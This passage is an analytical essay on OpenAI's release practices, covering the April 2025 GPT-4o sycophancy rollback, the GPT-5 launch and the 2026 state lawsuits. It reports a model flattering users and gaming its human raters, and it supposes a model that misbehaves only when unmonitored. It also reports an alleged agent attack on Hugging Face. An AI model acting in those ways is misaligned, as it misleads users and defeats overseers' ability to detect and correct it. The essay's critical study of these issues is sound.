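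Slow harms are hard to measure even when researchers look for them. The complaint also cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the association doesn't show whether the heavy use or the loneliness came first. To find out, a developer would need to compare similar people with and without the new model for months. If it gives everyone the model on the same day, it has no comparison group, and any later change in users' wellbeing could be due to the model, the time of year or the news.

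Some effects appear only when a large part of society uses a system. One lawyer who cites a court decision that ChatGPT invented wastes a judge's afternoon, but when many lawyers do it, courts have to check citations they used to trust. Mark Klingensmith, a Florida appeals judge quoted in the complaint, said the number of filings containing AI misuse had grown since he first raised the problem in 2024. A 1% release would have produced too few bad filings to make courts change how they work. A full release can therefore reveal a problem that a partial one can't, but only once courts are already dealing with it.

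If nobody recognises the behaviour as a fault, the share of cases reported, s, is zero, and no number of messages will produce a report. OpenAI came close to this situation in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company released and then withdrew an update that flattered its users. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

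To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trained it on examples of ideal responses, then had it write its own responses and rewarded the better ones. The reward depended on several signals, including whether a response was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

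OpenAI checked the new model in four ways before releasing it:

- automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality;
- experienced staff held conversations with the model to judge how it felt to use;
- safety tests looked mainly for help that it might give to malicious users;
- an A/B test gave it to a small number of real users.

The automated test results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results from users counted for more. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

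The A/B test failed because of what it measured, not because it was too small. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people judging it, so that its responses look better without being better. A test that asks people which response they prefer will therefore count this fault as an improvement, and adding more people only makes the wrong result more precise. A small test that measured sycophancy directly could have worked. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic responses from 5% to 10%, graders would have needed to read only about 220 responses from each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

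OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI said this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day.

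The faulty model was therefore everyone's default for at least two days before OpenAI acted, and some people had it for about four. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. About 160 million of them used it on a given day that spring. OpenAI did not estimate how many people made a bad decision because of the update, and a rollback can't reverse those decisions.

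The full release revealed in a weekend a problem the small test had missed. The kind of feedback probably mattered more than the amount. Someone in an A/B test clicks a button or picks one of two responses, whereas someone annoyed by constant praise can post an example for others to compare with their own. If OpenAI had invited a few thousand people to write comments, they might have found the problem just as quickly.

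OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because it promised to add an opt-in testing stage for some updates. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and to block a release over faults in behaviour, even when user data looked good. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what was different. It promised to announce even subtle changes from then on and to list their known limitations.

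GPT-5 gave OpenAI its first major chance to apply these lessons. Before the August launch, OpenAI fixed the testing gap that caused the April failure by measuring sycophancy in the laboratory and in A/B tests. But it left a closely related gap open. OpenAI had acknowledged in May that its pre-release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance, and GPT-5 launched without a test for it. OpenAI's own measurements later showed that the August model often handled conversations involving emotional reliance badly.

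### The case for giving everyone a model at once

OpenAI argues that it can't predict every problem, and that "real-world use helps us spot problems" which its tests miss. The events of April support this. But learning from real use doesn't require hundreds of millions of users, as the 1% release in the table shows. From a larger release, a developer mainly learns about rarer faults, unusual groups of users and effects on society as a whole. All three are worth learning about, but the developer can learn about the first two by expanding the release over a week or two.

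OpenAI has also long argued that releasing its systems gives society time to adapt. People who have used current AI can better decide what their children's school should allow, or whether to believe a company's claims about its next model. This is the best argument for OpenAI's August 2025 release, because few free users had been using a reasoning model, and most people's idea of AI came from fast models that were noticeably worse at hard problems. But the router made it hard to recognise the better model, so a free user who got a good answer to a hard problem could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

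Equal access is another reason to release a model to everyone at once, and OpenAI connects it with its mission to benefit all of humanity. If a model gives better health advice, it seems unfair for people who can pay $20 a month to get it first. This is a strong objection to staging access by plan, but not by lottery, because a random 1% of all users would include both rich and poor, and the others would wait only a few days. Releasing a model to everyone also exposes everyone to its faults, and free users have fewer ways to avoid them. When people disliked GPT-5's manner, subscribers soon got GPT-4o back, but free users did not.

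The case for wide release depends most on how easily the developer can reverse it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can replace a faulty model for everyone within about a day, as it did in April. It can't do this with the gpt-oss models, which people have already downloaded. In the calculation above, a quicker fix reduces r, which multiplies the only term that grows with the size of the release. If a fix took one day instead of three, full release would cause 2,550 cases and a 1% release 75. If it took an hour, the totals would be about 154 and 51. A developer that could reliably detect and fix faults within an hour would therefore have little reason to release a model in stages, at least if individual cases are not very serious.

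OpenAI needed most of three days in April to recognise the problem and take its first step against it. That was quick compared with the weeks or months a slow harm would take.

### The case against

When everyone uses the same default model, one mistake by the developer affects everyone at once. OpenAI made a similar point after the April rollback, writing that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million people, and that so many people's dependence on one system for guidance gave it a responsibility to adjust. The best counterargument is that a single default is also easier to repair. If ChatGPT's users were spread across 20 models with 20 different faults, each fault would affect fewer people, but OpenAI would have to find and fix all of them. This argument applies mainly to faults that people notice and report.

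The argument from reversibility weakens as people come to depend on a model, because the model gets harder to withdraw the longer they use it. OpenAI could withdraw the April update without much protest because people had used it for only a few days. It had much more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o in August, after more than a year in which people had built projects and habits around it, and restored it to subscribers within days. This is a particular problem when harms emerge slowly, because by the time a developer discovers that a model makes some people emotionally dependent, those people will find its removal most painful.

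Staging doesn't prevent this, since people in an early group also get attached, but a developer that finds a problem during the first stage has fewer of them to disappoint. Longer notice before a model's retirement also helps.

Another objection is that mass release makes people test subjects without their knowledge. Many ChatGPT users probably didn't know in April that the model they relied on had changed, because OpenAI had done little to tell them. Florida adds in its complaint that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. In September 2025, subscribers made a similar objection when they discovered that OpenAI was testing safety routing on their chats.

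In OpenAI's defence, any software release is partly an experiment on people, even a staged one. Asking for consent to every small change would be tiresome, and volunteer testers are not typical of the public. But none of this justifies telling people so little about an update. A clear announcement takes almost no effort, and it helps people recognise that a sudden change in ChatGPT's manner comes from the model rather than from something they said.

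OpenAI defends iterative deployment as a way of learning to handle more powerful AI. The most serious objection is that the lessons may not carry over. Sycophancy was easy to see once people looked for it, and no single flattering answer was a disaster. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might cause a disaster the first time, before anyone could learn from it. And if a model behaved badly only when it found no signs of monitoring, users would have nothing to report.

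Some dangers also arise before a model is released to the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that it uses in its public models. If so, this harm did not depend on the size of ChatGPT's launches, and watching ChatGPT's users would not have revealed the danger.

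Some of what OpenAI learned should still carry over, because it concerns the company more than the model. In April it learned not to dismiss testers' sense that something is wrong because the metrics look good. That lesson would be at least as useful with a more dangerous system. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to delay GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards also suggests it does not treat every release the same way. But the delay followed tests of Astra's hacking ability, not anything OpenAI had learned from ChatGPT's users.

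### What August 2025 taught

OpenAI learned three things from the launch of GPT-5 that outsiders could also see. Users were so attached to GPT-4o that a more capable model did not make up for losing it. Many disliked waiting for an answer, even though the longer wait usually produced a better one. The default also affected which models people used far more than the menu did, since the share of free users who reached a reasoning model each day rose from less than 1% to 7% once they no longer had to ask for it.

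OpenAI could have learned all three from a much smaller release. About 215 million free users were probably active each day, so a random 1% would have been more than two million people, enough to measure the 7% to within about 0.03 percentage points. Removing GPT-4o from 1% of individual subscribers would have affected roughly 230,000 people, some of whom would certainly have complained. To learn whether delay drove people away, OpenAI needed a comparison group without the router, which a partial release would have provided.

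Some things were harder to learn before the full release. The anger over GPT-4o grew partly because so many people lost it on the same day and found each other online. OpenAI might not have taken much notice of complaints from a smaller group. Full release also tested whether OpenAI had enough computing power, and the rollout took about two days partly because it was so large. These lessons are useful for running a popular service, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 was safe.

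OpenAI learned these lessons because the evidence was hard to miss. People complain when they lose a favourite model, and they close the app when they get tired of waiting. They do neither when they believe a wrong answer from the fast model, or when they slowly come to rely on ChatGPT instead of friends. In the usage data, people who rely on it this way may look like satisfied customers. OpenAI later wrote a test for emotional reliance that would have worked equally well before the launch.

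Learning mainly from complaints and usage is risky. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted a measure of what users liked, and it later concluded that it should have been more critical of such measures. It relied on such a measure again in December, when it concluded that free users preferred chat without automatic reasoning, though it may have been right.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Several American states have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it released ChatGPT too carelessly. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true.

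Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. According to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state's central claim is that OpenAI knowingly released and marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped people plan shootings and made minors dependent on it, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In September, Florida requested a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

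OpenAI responded to Florida's lawsuit by citing its protections for young people. California Insider's *OpenAI sued by Florida over claims company put profit over safety* quotes a spokesperson who listed parental tools, age prediction, and a more protective version of ChatGPT for anyone whose age is uncertain. The spokesperson added, "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back".

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. The states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of rushing out releases without enough testing, and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent. According to Stanciuc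 (2026) in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the states want penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT works, and limits on the development of models that can improve themselves. Texas filed a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. The states replied that the current version might be no less dangerous, and the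 watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of its protections did not work as intended.

The complaints describe terrible individual cases, which can't show how often ChatGPT causes such harm among its hundreds of millions of users. Some of the statistics are also weaker evidence than they seem. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That could be a sign of sycophancy, but "yes" is also the correct answer to many questions people ask.

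OpenAI also can't fully excuse a death it could have prevented at a reasonable cost by pointing out that the same fault left millions of other people unharmed.

Florida challenges OpenAI's account of April 2025 most directly by claiming that sycophancy was a feature designed to draw people into longer conversations. OpenAI describes it as an accident, caused by several changes that had each seemed helpful. The rollback fits OpenAI's version better, since a company that wanted this behaviour would have had less reason to remove it within days. But Florida can argue that the release was careless without proving that anyone intended the flattery. OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained the model partly on users' approval, had no release test for sycophancy, and launched the update after some of its expert testers had said that something felt wrong.
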